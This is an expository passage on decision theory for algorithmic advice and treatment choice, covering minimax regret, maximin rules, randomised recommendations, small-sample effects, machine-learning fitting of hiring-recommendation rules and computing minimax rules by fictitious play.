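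Minimax regret also changes its recommendations at lower values of κ than maximin does. It recommends rejecting type A from a κ of about 0.4 and switches type E from "hire" to "reject" at about 1.4, while maximin makes the type E switch at about 4.1. The ratios in the published experiments, roughly 0.9 to 1.7, lie on both sides of minimax regret's switch for type E. A designer who uses regret therefore needs a good estimate of κ for type E, while one who uses maximin would recommend hiring type E across almost that whole range.

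### The midpoint of the bounds

With two options, minimax regret favors advice when the midpoint of the range of possible gains from it is positive. In the group the manager always rejects, the gain lies between 2q − 1 and q, so the midpoint is positive when q is above 1/3, the regret threshold.

The same rule appears in work on choosing treatments directly. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers records in which unmeasured factors may have influenced who got a treatment, so the data give only lower and upper bounds on its effect. If the designer may not randomise, the minimax-regret policy treats when the bounds sum to more than zero. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, study outcomes with an order but no natural scale. They give different values to treating people who would benefit and people who would not. Nobody sees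 the same person with and without treatment, so even a randomised trial gives only bounds on the share who benefit. Their policy treats when the midpoint of those bounds exceeds a threshold, which is one half if helping one person counts as much as harming another.

Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, compares several criteria. Minimax regret without randomisation is equivalent to weighting the best and worst cases equally. Another criterion, for healthcare, departs from standard care only if the lower bound on the benefit is above zero. Maximin gain applies the same rule to recommendations, with the unassisted decision as standard care.

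However, the midpoint is not an estimate of the effect. In an example from Cui, a treatment raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points in two equally large groups. The bounds include zero in both groups, but the midpoint is positive in one and negative in the other, so a designer who applies the rule to each group withholds a useful treatment from half the population. With bounds for the whole population, she would have treated everyone. For recommendations, the midpoint also depends on the assumed κ.

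### Advice by lottery

Randomising reduces the largest regret further. If the effect of acting lies between a negative L and a positive U, Cui shows that acting with probability U/(U − L) limits the regret to −LU/(U − L), which is less than the largest regret from always acting or never acting. For the group whom the manager always rejects, this rule recommends a hire with probability q/(1 − q) when q is below one half. With q = 0.4, it is the earlier lottery, which recommended a hire with probability 2/3 and had a largest regret of 0.133.

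Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, trace this formula to Manski and show that it is the only minimax-regret choice when the designer knows the bounds exactly. They also show that, under their assumptions, every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. The criterion matters so much in these problems because the designer can't eliminate any rule as plainly worse than another.

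If the designer estimates the bounds from a sample, sampling error already makes the choice partly random. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) finds that the minimax-regret rule adds randomisation only if the range left open by the data is large compared with the sampling noise. The rule then works like adding artificial noise to the estimate and acting if the total is positive. The noisier the data, the less artificial noise is needed. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, when the range is large enough, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest worst-case regret, and all of them randomise for some samples. They favour the one that randomises least, because policymakers may not want to apply a policy to only part of a population.

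Other versions of the problem lead to lotteries too. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that a designer who minimises the average squared regret always randomises, however narrow the range. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) finds that lotteries can be best for a designer who works with a set of priors, even if she judges regret after seeing the data. Theorists often interpret the probability as a share, as in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026), where the decision-maker chooses what fraction of a population gets a new policy.

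Opocher thinks such rules have very limited practical use, because it is hard to imagine a policymaker who assigns an intervention to a whole population at random. Recommendations seem easier to randomise, since a person still makes the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess consider only non-random rules but call random ones a natural extension.

For type E, the best lottery recommends "hire" 60% of the time and "reject" 40% of the time, which lowers the largest regret from 0.24 to 0.14. Applicants could object that two people whom the algorithm cannot tell apart could get opposite advice, as Cui notes of random rules in general. A rejected applicant could not be given a reason, based on his own record, why the software had advised against him. For type A, the best lottery recommends "reject" 70% of the time and makes no recommendation otherwise, which lowers the largest regret from 0.11 to 0.09.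 Using both lotteries lowers the largest regret of the whole rule from 9.1 points to 6.6.

That calculation assumes people respond to the advice as they would without the lottery. Montiel Olea and colleagues make a similar assumption for treatments, that giving a policy to some people doesn't affect others. Advice does have spillover effects, because a manager judges each recommendation by what she knows about the others. If the algorithm recommends rejecting type A and hiring everyone else, 60% of the applicants it advises against are bad. If it uses the two lotteries, that share falls to 53%, because some of the applicants it advises against are now type E. The applicants who get no recommendation are all type A, and 60% of them are bad.

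No recommendation would then be a worse sign about an applicant than a "reject". A manager who understood the rule might reject an applicant who received no recommendation but hire the same applicant after a "reject". This would violate monotonicity, the condition that a "reject" never makes her more willing to hire. The whole regret calculation depends on this condition. A manager who did not know about the lottery might respond as assumed, but then the firm would have to hide from her how the system works.

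Drawing lots among managers instead of applicants avoids the inversion. The firm could install three versions of the software, all of which recommend hiring types B, C and D. In 40% of offices the software would recommend rejecting A and E, in 30% it would recommend rejecting A and hiring E, and in the remaining 30% it would make no recommendation on A and recommend hiring E. Each type would get each recommendation with the same probability as before, and each manager would get consistent advice. Invariance is still doubtful, because a "reject" would be right 60% of the time in the second group of offices and only 50% of the time in the first, and managers who noticed would have reason to treat it differently.

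## What small samples add to the problem

Every threshold and lottery for the hiring experiment so far is based on treating the participants' mistake shares as exact, but these shares are estimates. The 52% share for type B comes from roughly 190 rejections, and a sample of that size could easily show 52% when the true share is 49%. That difference would change the advice, because at κ = 1 the maximin rule recommends hiring type B only if at least 50% of the rejections were mistakes.

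A larger file reduces this sampling error, but not the uncertainty about how people will respond to advice. If the file holds 63 type B applicants, of whom people rejected 20, the estimated share has a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 6,300 applicants, it falls to about 1 point. With either file, at κ = 1 and with a small compliance floor, a recommendation to hire gains between almost nothing and 0.17 per type B applicant.

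### Regret averaged over samples

To deal with sampling error, the designer can do as Wald did and judge a whole plan by how well it would do on average over all the samples she might draw. If the true averages of two options differ by d, the regret of a plan is

d × (probability that the sample leads her to the worse option).

Suppose a firm tries two versions of its software on 50 users each, scores each user's result between 0 and 1, and adopts the version with the higher average. If the true averages differ by 0.02, the firm picks the worse version about 42% of the time but loses only 0.02 when it does, so its regret is about 0.008. If they differ by 0.2, the loss is ten times larger but happens only about 2% of the time, so the regret is about 0.004. The worst case is a difference of about 0.075, where the regret is 0.017. These figures use a normal approximation and assume every score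 is 0 or 1, which makes the scores as variable as possible.

In the 2004 paper that brought worst-case regret into economics, Manski found a ceiling on this regret that needs no such approximation. It uses an inequality by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, which limits how often averages of bounded quantities stray far from their true values. With N₁ and N₂ people in the two groups, the probability of picking the worse option is at most

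exp(−2d² / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂)).

Multiplying this by d and taking the worst possible d gives a largest regret of at most

½ · e^(−1/2) · √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂).

With 50 users per version, the worst d is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.061. The ceiling is about three and a half times the actual worst case because the formula holds for every distribution of results between 0 and 1 and every sample size. The worst d and the ceiling are both inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as many users.

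Neither number describes the sample the firm draws. Opocher stresses that a limit on regret is a guarantee about the method that produces recommendations, so a policymaker learns nothing from it about how good a particular recommendation is.

The calculation also relies on the firm caring about averages. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, study a decision-maker who cares about a quantile instead, such as the median result or the result of someone near the bottom. When the sample contains a fixed number of people on each treatment, every rule has the same largest regret, 1, so minimax regret can't be used to choose between rules. Suppose one treatment succeeds 50.1% of the time and the other never does. If the decision-maker picks the useless treatment more than 0.2% of the time, the overall success rate falls below one half and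 the median result drops from 1 (success) to 0 (failure), a regret of 1. The same happens to any rule that makes mistakes, however rarely, if the better treatment's success rate is close enough to one half. A hospital that wants to protect its worst-off patients therefore can't simply replace the average with a quantile.

### When the higher average loses

The natural procedure of picking the treatment with the higher average outcome doesn't always give the smallest worst-case regret. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, gives the exact rule that does for yes-or-no outcomes when a fair coin decides which treatment each participant gets. Each treatment gains one point per success and loses one per failure, and the rule picks the treatment with the higher score, using a coin toss to break ties.

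If both treatments have the same number of participants, the rule picks the one with the higher success rate. Otherwise it may not. For example, a treatment with 3 successes in 4 participants has a success rate of 75% and a score of 2. One with 13 successes in 20 has a success rate of 65% but a score of 6, so the rule chooses it.

The reason is the worst case the rule guards against, in which the two true success rates are equally far from one half, on opposite sides. In that case, a failure of one treatment is as much evidence for the other as a success of the other would be, so every participant's outcome counts equally. A decision-maker who knows that success is rare has no reason to weight outcomes this way. If one treatment fails in both of its 2 cases and the other succeeds in 2 of 20, the scores are −2 and −16, and the rule chooses the first treatment, which had no successes.

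Such reversals need a very uneven split, and coin tosses would divide 24 people as unevenly as 4 and 20 only about once in 650 trials. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, concludes that picking the treatment with the higher average comes close to the exact rule in many cases, though not for very small samples and certain designs. For example, when the success rate of an existing treatment is already known and only the new treatment needs testing, comparing the new treatment's observed rate with the known one is nearly optimal. A designer who knows how people will respond does much the same thing when she compares an observed mistake share with a fixed threshold.

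Conventional hypothesis tests do worse by this standard. A designer who recommended a hire only when the mistake share was significantly above 50% at the usual 5% level would need at least 15 mistakes in 20 rejections. With a true share of 52%, a sample would meet that threshold about 3% of the time. In *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, Manski (2019) objects that such tests fix the two error rates by convention, typically at 5% and 20%, and prefers rules that take into account both the probability and the size of each error.

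### Types with few or no cases

A real dataset describes applicants by many characteristics, and splitting it by all of them leaves few cases in each group, so the designer has to decide how finely to split it.

Manski's ceiling on regret seemed to support dividing a population finely. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and the planner can choose one treatment for everybody or one for each group. One treatment for everybody can have a regret of 0.5, because each group may need the treatment that fails in the other. If the planner tries each treatment on one person in each group and then chooses separately, the ceiling is 0.43. So four participants are enough to justify separate choices if the planner judges by the worst case.

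Stoye's 2009 paper shows that if the planner assumes nothing about how the groups resemble each other, the exact minimax-regret rule for each group uses only that group's own data. With 100 participants and a characteristic that takes 1,000 equally common values, at least 90% of the values have no participant, and for those the rule assigns treatment by coin toss. When the characteristic is continuous, such as blood pressure measured exactly, the rule can ignore the whole trial because the chance that a new patient matches any participant is zero.

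Stoye called this stronger result "pathological" and regarded Manski's result about small samples as an approximation to it. He wrote that medical researchers may want to know whether a treatment works differently in Black and white patients, but they would hardly ignore everything they had learned from white patients when they treated Black ones. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski lists the no-data result among the arguments against minimax regret.

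The problem comes mostly from assuming that neighbouring groups may be completely unrelated, which makes the data on one irrelevant to the other. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, avoids this by limiting how much a characteristic can matter. Suppose outcomes are yes-or-no, equal numbers of people receive each treatment, and a treatment's success rate can differ between groups by at most some fixed amount. If that limit is below a first threshold, the minimax-regret rule ignores the characteristic and pools everybody. If it is above a second, higher threshold, the rule uses only a group's own data to choose its treatment. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves them.

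*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* applies the same kind of limit to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The government scored 293 villages and built schools in 132 of the highest-ranking ones. The question is whether it should also build in the top-scoring fifth of the villages that missed out. None of those villages received a school, so their data alone can't show how much a school would raise enrolment there. But if average enrolment can change only by a limited amount for each point of the score, villages above the cut-off provide evidence about those below it, and closer villages provide more. For a plausible range of limits, the minimax-regret rule is not to build, because the gain in enrolment would not cover the cost.

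The maximin rule for recommendations has the structure that Stoye criticised, because it calculates the mistake shares separately for each type of applicant. This works with five types and thousands of decisions. With full CVs, however, no two applicants are alike, so the designer needs some assumption that similar applicants lead to similar mistakes. The machine-learning methods in the next section provide one.

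### Both uncertainties at once

Stoye's 2007 paper combines a finite sample with a gap that no sample can fill. Some share of the population never appears in the trial, for instance because only volunteers take part, and these people may react quite differently. The paper has three main results:

- A small enough gap makes no difference to the choice. With 100 participants, the planner can behave as if the trial covered everybody as long as it misses no more than about 11% of the population. With 400 participants, the limit is about 6%.
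- For a given gap, there is a sample size beyond which extra participants stop improving the guarantee. If the trial misses 10% of the population, the largest regret falls to 0.05 at 127 participants and stays there.
- If the trial misses at least half the population, the guarantee is the same with one participant as with a million.

The second result concerns only the worst case, in which the two treatments do equally well among the trial's participants. A larger trial then only confirms the tie, and the better choice depends on the people outside the trial. If one treatment is clearly better among the participants, a larger trial still helps the planner see this. The result also requires her to know the size of the gap between the trial and the population. If she knows only a range, she has to plan for the largest gap in it, and if the trial might have missed nearly everybody, planning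 for the worst case again means ignoring the trial.

The same thing happens with recommendations, and much sooner. In the earlier example, the manager always rejects a group of applicants, κ = 1, costs are equal and the compliance floor is close to zero. If the designer knows exactly what share of these rejections are mistakes, her regret is largest when that share is about 29%, where even the best lottery leaves a regret of 0.17 per applicant. If she has to estimate the share, six past cases are enough to guarantee the same maximum of 0.17. More cases help her if the true share is far from 29%, but they can't lower the maximum.

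*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* gives a test of which uncertainty matters more. Suppose a firm takes its estimate of the gain from advice from a trial at another company. The estimate has a standard error σ, and the firm believes that the gain among its own staff differs from the gain in the trial by at most k. If k is no more than √(π/2), or about 1.25, times σ, the minimax-regret choice is to look at the estimate alone and give the advice if it is positive. If k is larger, the firm needs a lottery, and one minimax-regret rule gives the advice with probability

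Φ(estimate / √(2k²/π − σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the estimated gain is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.05. If k is 0.04, the firm always gives the advice. If k is 0.10, it gives the advice with probability 83%. If a much larger trial finds the same gain with a standard error of only 0.01, and k is still 0.10, the probability falls to 78%. It falls even though the evidence for a gain in the trial is stronger, because the larger trial's estimate has less noise and the formula adds more to compensate.

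When sampling error is negligible, the firm can use a simpler method. It treats the estimated bounds as the true ones and computes the best lottery for them. With an estimated gain of 0.06 and k = 0.10, the bounds are −0.04 and 0.16, and the lottery gives the advice with probability 80%. The local-asymptotics paper recommends this method for datasets so large that the unknown response is the only real difficulty. If data are scarce and the response is almost fully known, the firm can set k to zero. The exact calculation is for cases in between, where sampling error and the unknown response both matter.

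Ordinary large-sample theory is a poor guide to those cases. It assumes that the sample grows while k stays fixed, so sampling error eventually disappears and many rules look equally good. The paper lets k shrink at the same rate as the sampling error, so the two stay comparable in size. This is a mathematical device, since collecting more records doesn't make a manager's response to advice more predictable.

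An exact minimax-regret rule also exists for finite samples if the errors follow a normal distribution with known variance and the set of possible states is convex and symmetric around zero. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* shows that this rule depends on a weighted sum of the observations. The weights give less bias but more noise than those that minimize the average squared error of the estimated gain. The minimax-regret rule therefore differs from acting on the sign of the estimate with the smallest average squared error.

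Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that a planner can't eliminate any rule as plainly worse than another, even a coin toss that ignores the data. When the bounds include both gains and losses, acting more often is better in some states and worse in others. A rule that was never worse than another would therefore have to act exactly as often as the other, whatever the true value of the quantity the data estimate. With normally distributed data, two rules that do this are the same rule. Different minimax-regret rules can also lead to different choices from the same data, so announcing the criterion doesn't commit a firm to a decision.

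### Twenty rejections of type B

McLaughlin and Spiess prove their maximin theorem for a designer who knows the joint distribution of outcomes, characteristics and unassisted decisions. Their abstract describes the training data as limited, but the theorem addresses only one limitation, that the data don't show how people respond to advice. When the sample is also small, they plug estimated shares into the same rule and give no guarantee about its finite-sample performance. In the terms of Manski's 2019 paper, this is an "as-if" maximin decision, which treats the estimates as true and guards against the worst case for whatever remains unknown.

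Extending the worst case to the sampling would not supply the missing guarantee in a useful form. If the designer considers every mistake share possible, the maximin procedure is never to advise, for the same reason that a maximin planner ignores a trial of a new treatment. She would stay silent even after seeing 10,000 type D rejections that were all mistakes. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove the general result.

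The designer can still calculate how many correct decisions estimation errors would lose. Suppose that 52% of type B rejections are mistakes, as published, and that she has 20 of these rejections on file. She recommends hiring if at least 10 of the 20 were mistakes, and she fails to do so about 34% of the time. If people followed every recommendation, advice to hire would reverse 52 wrong rejections and 48 right ones out of every 100, a net gain of 4 correct decisions. Since people reject 32% of type B applicants, failing to recommend hiring loses 0.32 × 0.04, or about 0.013 correct decisions per type B applicant. The share is close to the 50% threshold, which makes the error more likely but the loss smaller.

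The table repeats the calculation for a file of 315 applicants, 63 of each type. It leaves out type D, where every rejection was a mistake, so the estimate can't be wrong.

| Type | Right choice at κ = 1 | Relevant cases | Chance of missing it | Correct decisions lost per 100 applicants if everyone complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silence | 42 hires, 43% mistakes | 22% | 9.4 |
| B | Hire | 20 rejections, 52% mistakes | 34% | 1.3 |
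| C | Hire | 22 rejections, 58% mistakes | 16% | 5.6 |
| E | Hire | 21 rejections, 53% mistakes | 39% | 2.0 |

The expected loss from sampling error is largest for type A, nearly five times that for type B. The designer errs less often with type A, but when she does, she recommends rejecting applicants whom people judge better on their own. Over all five types, sampling error reduces correct decisions by about one per hundred, far less than the 12.6 by which the maximin rule can fall short when the designer knows every share exactly but not the response. This comparison slightly understates the loss from a small sample because it assumes that decisions are independent. In the experiment, each participant made 25 decisions, and someone who misjudges one type B applicant will probably misjudge others.

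These losses also depend on how people respond. If people followed only the good recommendations, the loss from silence on type B would be 0.17 per applicant instead of 0.013. A designer with 20 cases would still choose silence by mistake 34% of the time, so her expected loss from the small sample would be about 0.06 instead of 0.004.

A designer who minimises regret is better protected against this. If she knows the other shares, her threshold for recommending a hire for type B is a mistake share of about 38% rather than 50%. The mistake share in a sample of 20 falls below 38% only about 10% of the time. But she gives up the maximin rule's guarantee.

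*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2022) applies maximum regret to a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor estimates the probability that a patient is ill and acts as if the estimate were accurate. The threshold for treatment matters as much as the estimate, because an estimate close to the true probability can still lead to a bad decision if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

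She would need about 1,700 rejections, from a file of roughly 26,000 applicants of all types, for her estimate for type B to fall on the correct side of 50% in 95% of samples. If people follow every recommendation, the gain from the extra records is 1.3 more correct decisions per hundred type B applicants.

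## Fitting the rule with machine learning

When no two applicants are alike, the designer can't count mistakes for each type and has to fit the maximin rule with machine learning. McLaughlin and Spiess give two formulas for this, though they don't test either on data with many characteristics.

### What each record must hold

The designer needs a file of past cases, and each record must contain:

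- the characteristics X, exactly as the algorithm will have them when it gives advice (a review written a month after the hire doesn't count)
- the decision a person made without an algorithm
- whether that decision was a mistake, which depends on the outcomes of both options.

She also has to choose κ, the cost c₁ of rejecting a good applicant, and the cost c₂ of hiring a bad one. Recording which manager made each decision lets her test a model on managers it wasn't trained on.

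The file stops growing once the software is in use, because managers then decide with advice. Even their decisions on applicants without a recommendation may differ from unassisted ones. A firm that wants to refit the rule later has to leave some managers without the software.

### When the outcome is missing

A firm never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. This selective labels problem affects advice to hire, which depends on the share of good applicants among past rejections, but not advice to reject, which depends on the observable share of bad applicants among past hires. In medicine both shares are usually missing, because a doctor doesn't see how a treated patient would have done untreated, or the reverse.

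A common shortcut is to train a model on the people who were hired and apply it to everyone. In the supervisor firm's middle band, the manager hired 55 applicants, and 50 of them (91%) were good. A model trained on these hires would predict that 91% of her rejections were mistakes, far above the 50% threshold at κ = 1, and would recommend hiring the whole band. Only 10 of her 45 rejections (22%) were mistakes, because she also relied on her telephone calls.

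If the designer assumes nothing about rejected applicants, the share of good ones could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The maximin rule can then recommend only rejection, because all of them might be bad. Minimizing the largest regret doesn't help choose between advising hiring and staying silent for a group the manager always rejects, because both have a largest regret of 1 per applicant.

Differences in strictness between managers can narrow the range. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the problem in 2017, used such differences. Suppose the firm assigns applicants to managers at random, and a more lenient manager hires 90 out of every 100 middle-band applicants, 58 of them good. The band then contains between 58 and 68 good applicants per hundred. The stricter manager hires 50 good applicants per hundred and rejects 45 applicants, so between 8 and 18 of her rejections are mistakes,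 or 18% to 40%. A maximin designer would use the lower figure and recommend hiring from κ = 4.6, compared with 3.5 if she knew the true share.

Both of McLaughlin and Spiess's formulas assume that no outcomes are missing. This is realistic when the outcome becomes known whatever the person decides, as with a forecast of tomorrow's rain.

### Three classifiers

A classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a case belongs to some category. The plug-in method trains three of them:

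- m₁(x), the probability that a decision to hire was a mistake, using only past hires
- m₀(x), the probability that a decision to reject was a mistake, using only past rejections
- h(x), the probability that the person hires when unassisted, using all cases.

It then puts the estimates into the thresholds from the maximin rule, written as two scores:

- "reject": h(x) · [(c₁ + κc₂) · m₁(x) − c₁]
- "hire": (1 − h(x)) · [(κc₁ + c₂) · m₀(x) − c₂].

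The rule recommends the option with the higher score, or nothing if both scores are negative. Multiplying a positive score by ε/κ gives the guaranteed gain per applicant.

```
choose κ, c₁ and c₂ (if κ is below the compliance floor ε, set κ = ε)
split the file into five parts, keeping each manager's cases together
for each part:
    train m₁, m₀ and h on the other four parts
    for each case x in this part:
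        compute the "reject" score and the "hire" score
        recommend the higher one, or nothing if both are negative
    check the recommendations against what happened
if the checks are satisfactory, train m₁, m₀ and h on the whole file
```

### Learning the rule directly

The other method skips the probabilities and searches a set of candidate rules F for the one that would have worked best on the file. It chooses the rule f that maximizes the average of

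1{f(X) = 1} · [(κc₁ + c₂) · 1{rejected, good} − c₂ · 1{rejected}]
+ 1{f(X) = 0} · [(c₁ + κc₂) · 1{hired, bad} − c₁ · 1{hired}].

Each record therefore determines the reward for recommending against the manager's decision. If the manager hired the applicant, the reward for "reject" is κc₂ when the hire was bad and −c₁ when the hire was good. If the manager rejected the applicant, the reward for "hire" is κc₁ when the applicant was good and −c₂ when the applicant was bad. The reward is zero for agreeing with the manager or making no recommendation. This is cost-weighted classification, in which some errors count more than others.

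The table applies this to ten invented applicants, with κ = 2 and both costs equal to 1.

| Test score | Manager | Applicant | Reward for "reject" | Reward for "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Hired | Bad | 2 | 0 |
| 24 | Hired | Good | −1 | 0 |
| 31 | Hired | Bad | 2 | 0 |
| 45 | Rejected | Bad | 0 | −1 |
| 52 | Hired | Good | −1 | 0 |
| 60 | Rejected | Bad | 0 | −1 |
| 66 | Rejected | Good | 0 | 2 |
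| 73 | Rejected | Bad | 0 | −1 |
| 88 | Rejected | Good | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | Hired | Good | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the rule has to recommend rejection below one cut-off and hiring above another, and make no recommendation in between. "Reject" earns the most, 3 points, if it covers scores up to 31. "Hire" also earns 3 points if it starts at 66. With ε = 0.2, the total of 6 points corresponds to a guaranteed gain of 6 × 0.2/2 = 0.6 correct decisions on these ten applicants. In the worst case, the manager corrects a fifth of her four mistakes, a gain of 0.8, and reverses a tenth of two right decisions, a loss of 0.2.

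The plug-in method gives the same answer if its classifiers count cases in three bands: below 40, from 40 to 62, and above 62. In the top band, the manager rejected three of the four applicants, two of them by mistake, so the score for "hire" is 0.75 × (3 × 2/3 − 1) = 0.75 per applicant, or 3 for the band. The methods diverge when a classifier smooths over differences between cases or when the designer allows only simple rules.

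### Accuracy near the threshold

With κ = 2, the plug-in rule can recommend a hire once the chance that a rejection was a mistake reaches one third. If the manager hires 30% of similar applicants and the classifier puts this chance at 35%, the score for "hire" is 0.7 × (3 × 0.35 − 1) = 0.035 and the rule recommends hiring. At 32%, the score is −0.028 and the rule makes no recommendation. An error much larger than this three-point gap, such as estimating 90% when the true figure is 60%, does not change the advice unless "reject" also has a positive score.

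The usual measures of a classifier's accuracy can therefore mislead. The designer needs estimates that are well calibrated around the threshold. If the threshold is one third, for example, about a third of the rejections with estimates near one third should really be mistakes. She can check this by counting the mistakes among rejections that were not used in training and have estimates between, say, 25% and 40%. Methods that limit overfitting often pull estimates towards the average. If 15% of all rejections are mistakes, the model might estimate 19% for a group in which the true share is 25%. At κ = 4 the threshold is 20%, so the rule would miss this group.

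Changing κ moves the threshold and therefore the region where the classifier has to be accurate. With the plug-in method, the designer can compute the rule for a new κ from the same three classifiers, but with direct learning she has to repeat the search because κ is part of every reward.

### Simple rules

A hospital may want a treatment rule simple enough to fit on a card. In 2018, the economists Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov studied how to choose treatments under such limits. Their method, empirical welfare maximization, estimates the average outcome under each permitted rule and picks the rule with the best estimate. Typical permitted rules are a cut-off on a weighted sum of characteristics and a decision tree with at most two yes-or-no questions per case. In 2021, Susan Athey and Stefan Wager extended the method to records that did not come from experiments.

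Learning a recommendation rule directly is a version of the same idea, but the formula can select the wrong rule when the designer can't withhold recommendations. Suppose the supervisor firm's software has to make a recommendation for every applicant, using a single cut-off on the test score, with κ = 1 and ε = 0.2. If the cut-off lies between the low and middle bands, advice to reject low scorers earns 30 and advice to hire middle scorers earns −25. The total of 5 is higher than for any other cut-off, so the formula selects this one. In the worst case, however, the manager follows only a fifth of the useful advice and all of the harmful advice, and the firm loses 25 − 6 = 19. With a cut-off between the middle and high bands, the total is −15 and the firm can lose at most 15, so this is the maximin choice.

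McLaughlin and Spiess write the formula for any set of rules without mentioning this problem. The formula does select the maximin rule if the designer can replace every "hire", or every "reject", with no recommendation, because she would then never keep a group of recommendations with a negative total gain, and the remaining gains all shrink by the same factor ε/κ.

### Testing on other records

Both methods look better on the records used to fit them than they will in practice. Suppose a file has 100 rejections, κ = 2, and a third of the rejections are mistakes whatever the applicant's score. The average reward for "hire" is then 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0, so the true gain is zero at every cut-off. But if the designer tries every cut-off and keeps the one with the highest total reward on the file, that total will average more than 10. With ε = 0.2, she would report a guaranteed gain of about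 one correct decision per hundred rejections.

She can avoid this by fitting the rule on one part of the file and calculating the gain on another. In their study of ordinal outcomes, Zhang and colleagues divide the data into three equal parts. They use one to train the models, one to choose the rule and one to evaluate it, then rotate the parts so that each is used for all three purposes.

### Correcting for errors in the models

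If the file contains every outcome, the rewards in direct learning involve no estimates. If the designer uses a model to fill in missing outcomes, the model's errors affect the rewards. An orthogonal score can reduce this effect.

Suppose a firm hires half of a group by lottery, and 60% of the group are good but the model predicts 50%. An orthogonal score starts from the prediction and adds a correction for each person hired, equal to the gap between outcome and prediction divided by the probability of being hired. The average correction across the group is 0.5 × 0.10/0.5 = 0.10, which removes the error. If the firm wrongly thinks it hired people with probability 55%, the average correction is 0.5 × 0.10/0.55 = 0.091, and the estimate is less than one percentage point too low. The remaining error is roughly the product of the errors in the predicted outcome and the hiring probability, so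 it is very small when both are small.

Zhang and colleagues build such scores for their minimax-regret rule, which uses the midpoint of the bounds on the probability of benefit. Each bound is the largest or smallest of several estimates, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. So they replace each maximum with a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the largest estimate. Increasing that weight brings the average closer to the true maximum but magnifies errors in the outcome model.

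In simulations with 500 to 5,000 records and trees that ask at most two questions per case, the corrected scores led to much lower regret than the uncorrected scores over much of the range of model quality. The smoothing made little difference. With 5,000 records and very accurate models, the uncorrected scores did better, because the corrections add noise.

Their application to 8,319 American workers with retirement accounts examines whether having an account through one's main employer improves health. The result can depend heavily on the designer's values. When the required probability of benefit rose from 25% to 30%, the share of people for whom the rule recommended such an account fell from about 80% to 50%.

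These corrections assume that the file records everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A manager who calls former employers violates that assumption, so orthogonal scores can't fix the selective labels problem in her file. The scores are more useful when the decisions came from a lottery or a trial.

### What the fitted rule still guarantees

If the designer knows the mistake shares exactly and the conditions on people's responses hold, the maximin rule can't make the average result worse. A rule based on estimates can. The possible loss is limited, though, because silence has a score of exactly zero and needs no estimate. With equal costs, κ of at least 1 and a known h(x), advice against one kind of decision can lose at most

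(1 + 1/κ) × (share of cases with that decision) × (error in the estimated mistake share)

per case. If people reject 32% of a group, κ = 1 and the estimate is 5 percentage points too high, the loss is at most 0.032, or about three correct decisions per hundred applicants. The designer doesn't know the size of her error, but she can use a held-out part of the file to estimate it.

Guarantees for learned rules, however, usually compare the learned rule with the best rule the designer permitted. If she doesn't permit silence, even that best rule may do worse than unassisted decisions, as with the supervisor firm's single cut-off. The guarantees also get weaker as the set of permitted rules becomes richer. In the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove, part of the excess regret grows with the square root of the ratio of a measure of this richness to the number of records.

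Opocher distinguishes between exact and rate optimality. A method is rate-optimal if no other method's worst-case regret falls faster as the sample grows, ignoring constant factors. Two methods can both be rate-optimal even if one has ten times the regret of the other at every sample size, so rate optimality is little help in choosing a method for a file of 315 applicants. Opocher also notes that most of the theory assumes the rule will apply to the same population that supplied the data. This assumption would fail if applicants started practising for the firm's test.

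### Computing minimax rules as a game

The maximin recommendation rule has a formula, but most minimax-regret rules for small samples do not, so researchers compute them numerically by playing out Wald's game between the designer and Nature.

Fictitious play is the oldest method of this kind. In each round, each player finds the best reply to the mixture of the other's past plays and adds it to their own mixture. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that for finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the results converge to the solution.

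For example, in the earlier choice between advising and withholding advice, advising has a regret of 0.2 if users are indiscriminate, and withholding has a regret of 0.4 if they are selective.

1. The designer starts with "advise". Nature's best reply is indiscriminate users, and the designer's best reply to them is "withhold".
2. The designer's mixture is now half and half, with a regret of 0.2 for selective users and 0.1 for indiscriminate ones. Nature adds selective users. Against an even mixture of users, advising is better, with an average regret of 0.1 compared with 0.2.
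3. The designer now advises with probability 2/3, and her regret is 0.133 for both kinds of user. Nature can pick either, and picks indiscriminate users.

Nature's mixture is now one third selective users and two thirds indiscriminate ones. Both of the designer's options have an average regret of at least 0.133 against this mixture, so no lottery over them can have a smaller worst-case regret than her current one. Each round of the method gives an upper and a lower limit on the smallest achievable worst-case regret, and the designer can stop when the two are close enough.

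*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) applies the method to choosing between two treatments after a trial with yes-or-no outcomes. Nature chooses from a grid of about a million pairs of success rates. The designer's reply is easy to compute because, for each possible trial result, she picks the treatment with the higher expected success rate given Nature's mixture. With 300 patients per treatment, more than 10^13,600 rules without lotteries remain even after using a symmetry of the problem to reduce the number, but the method does not need to list them.

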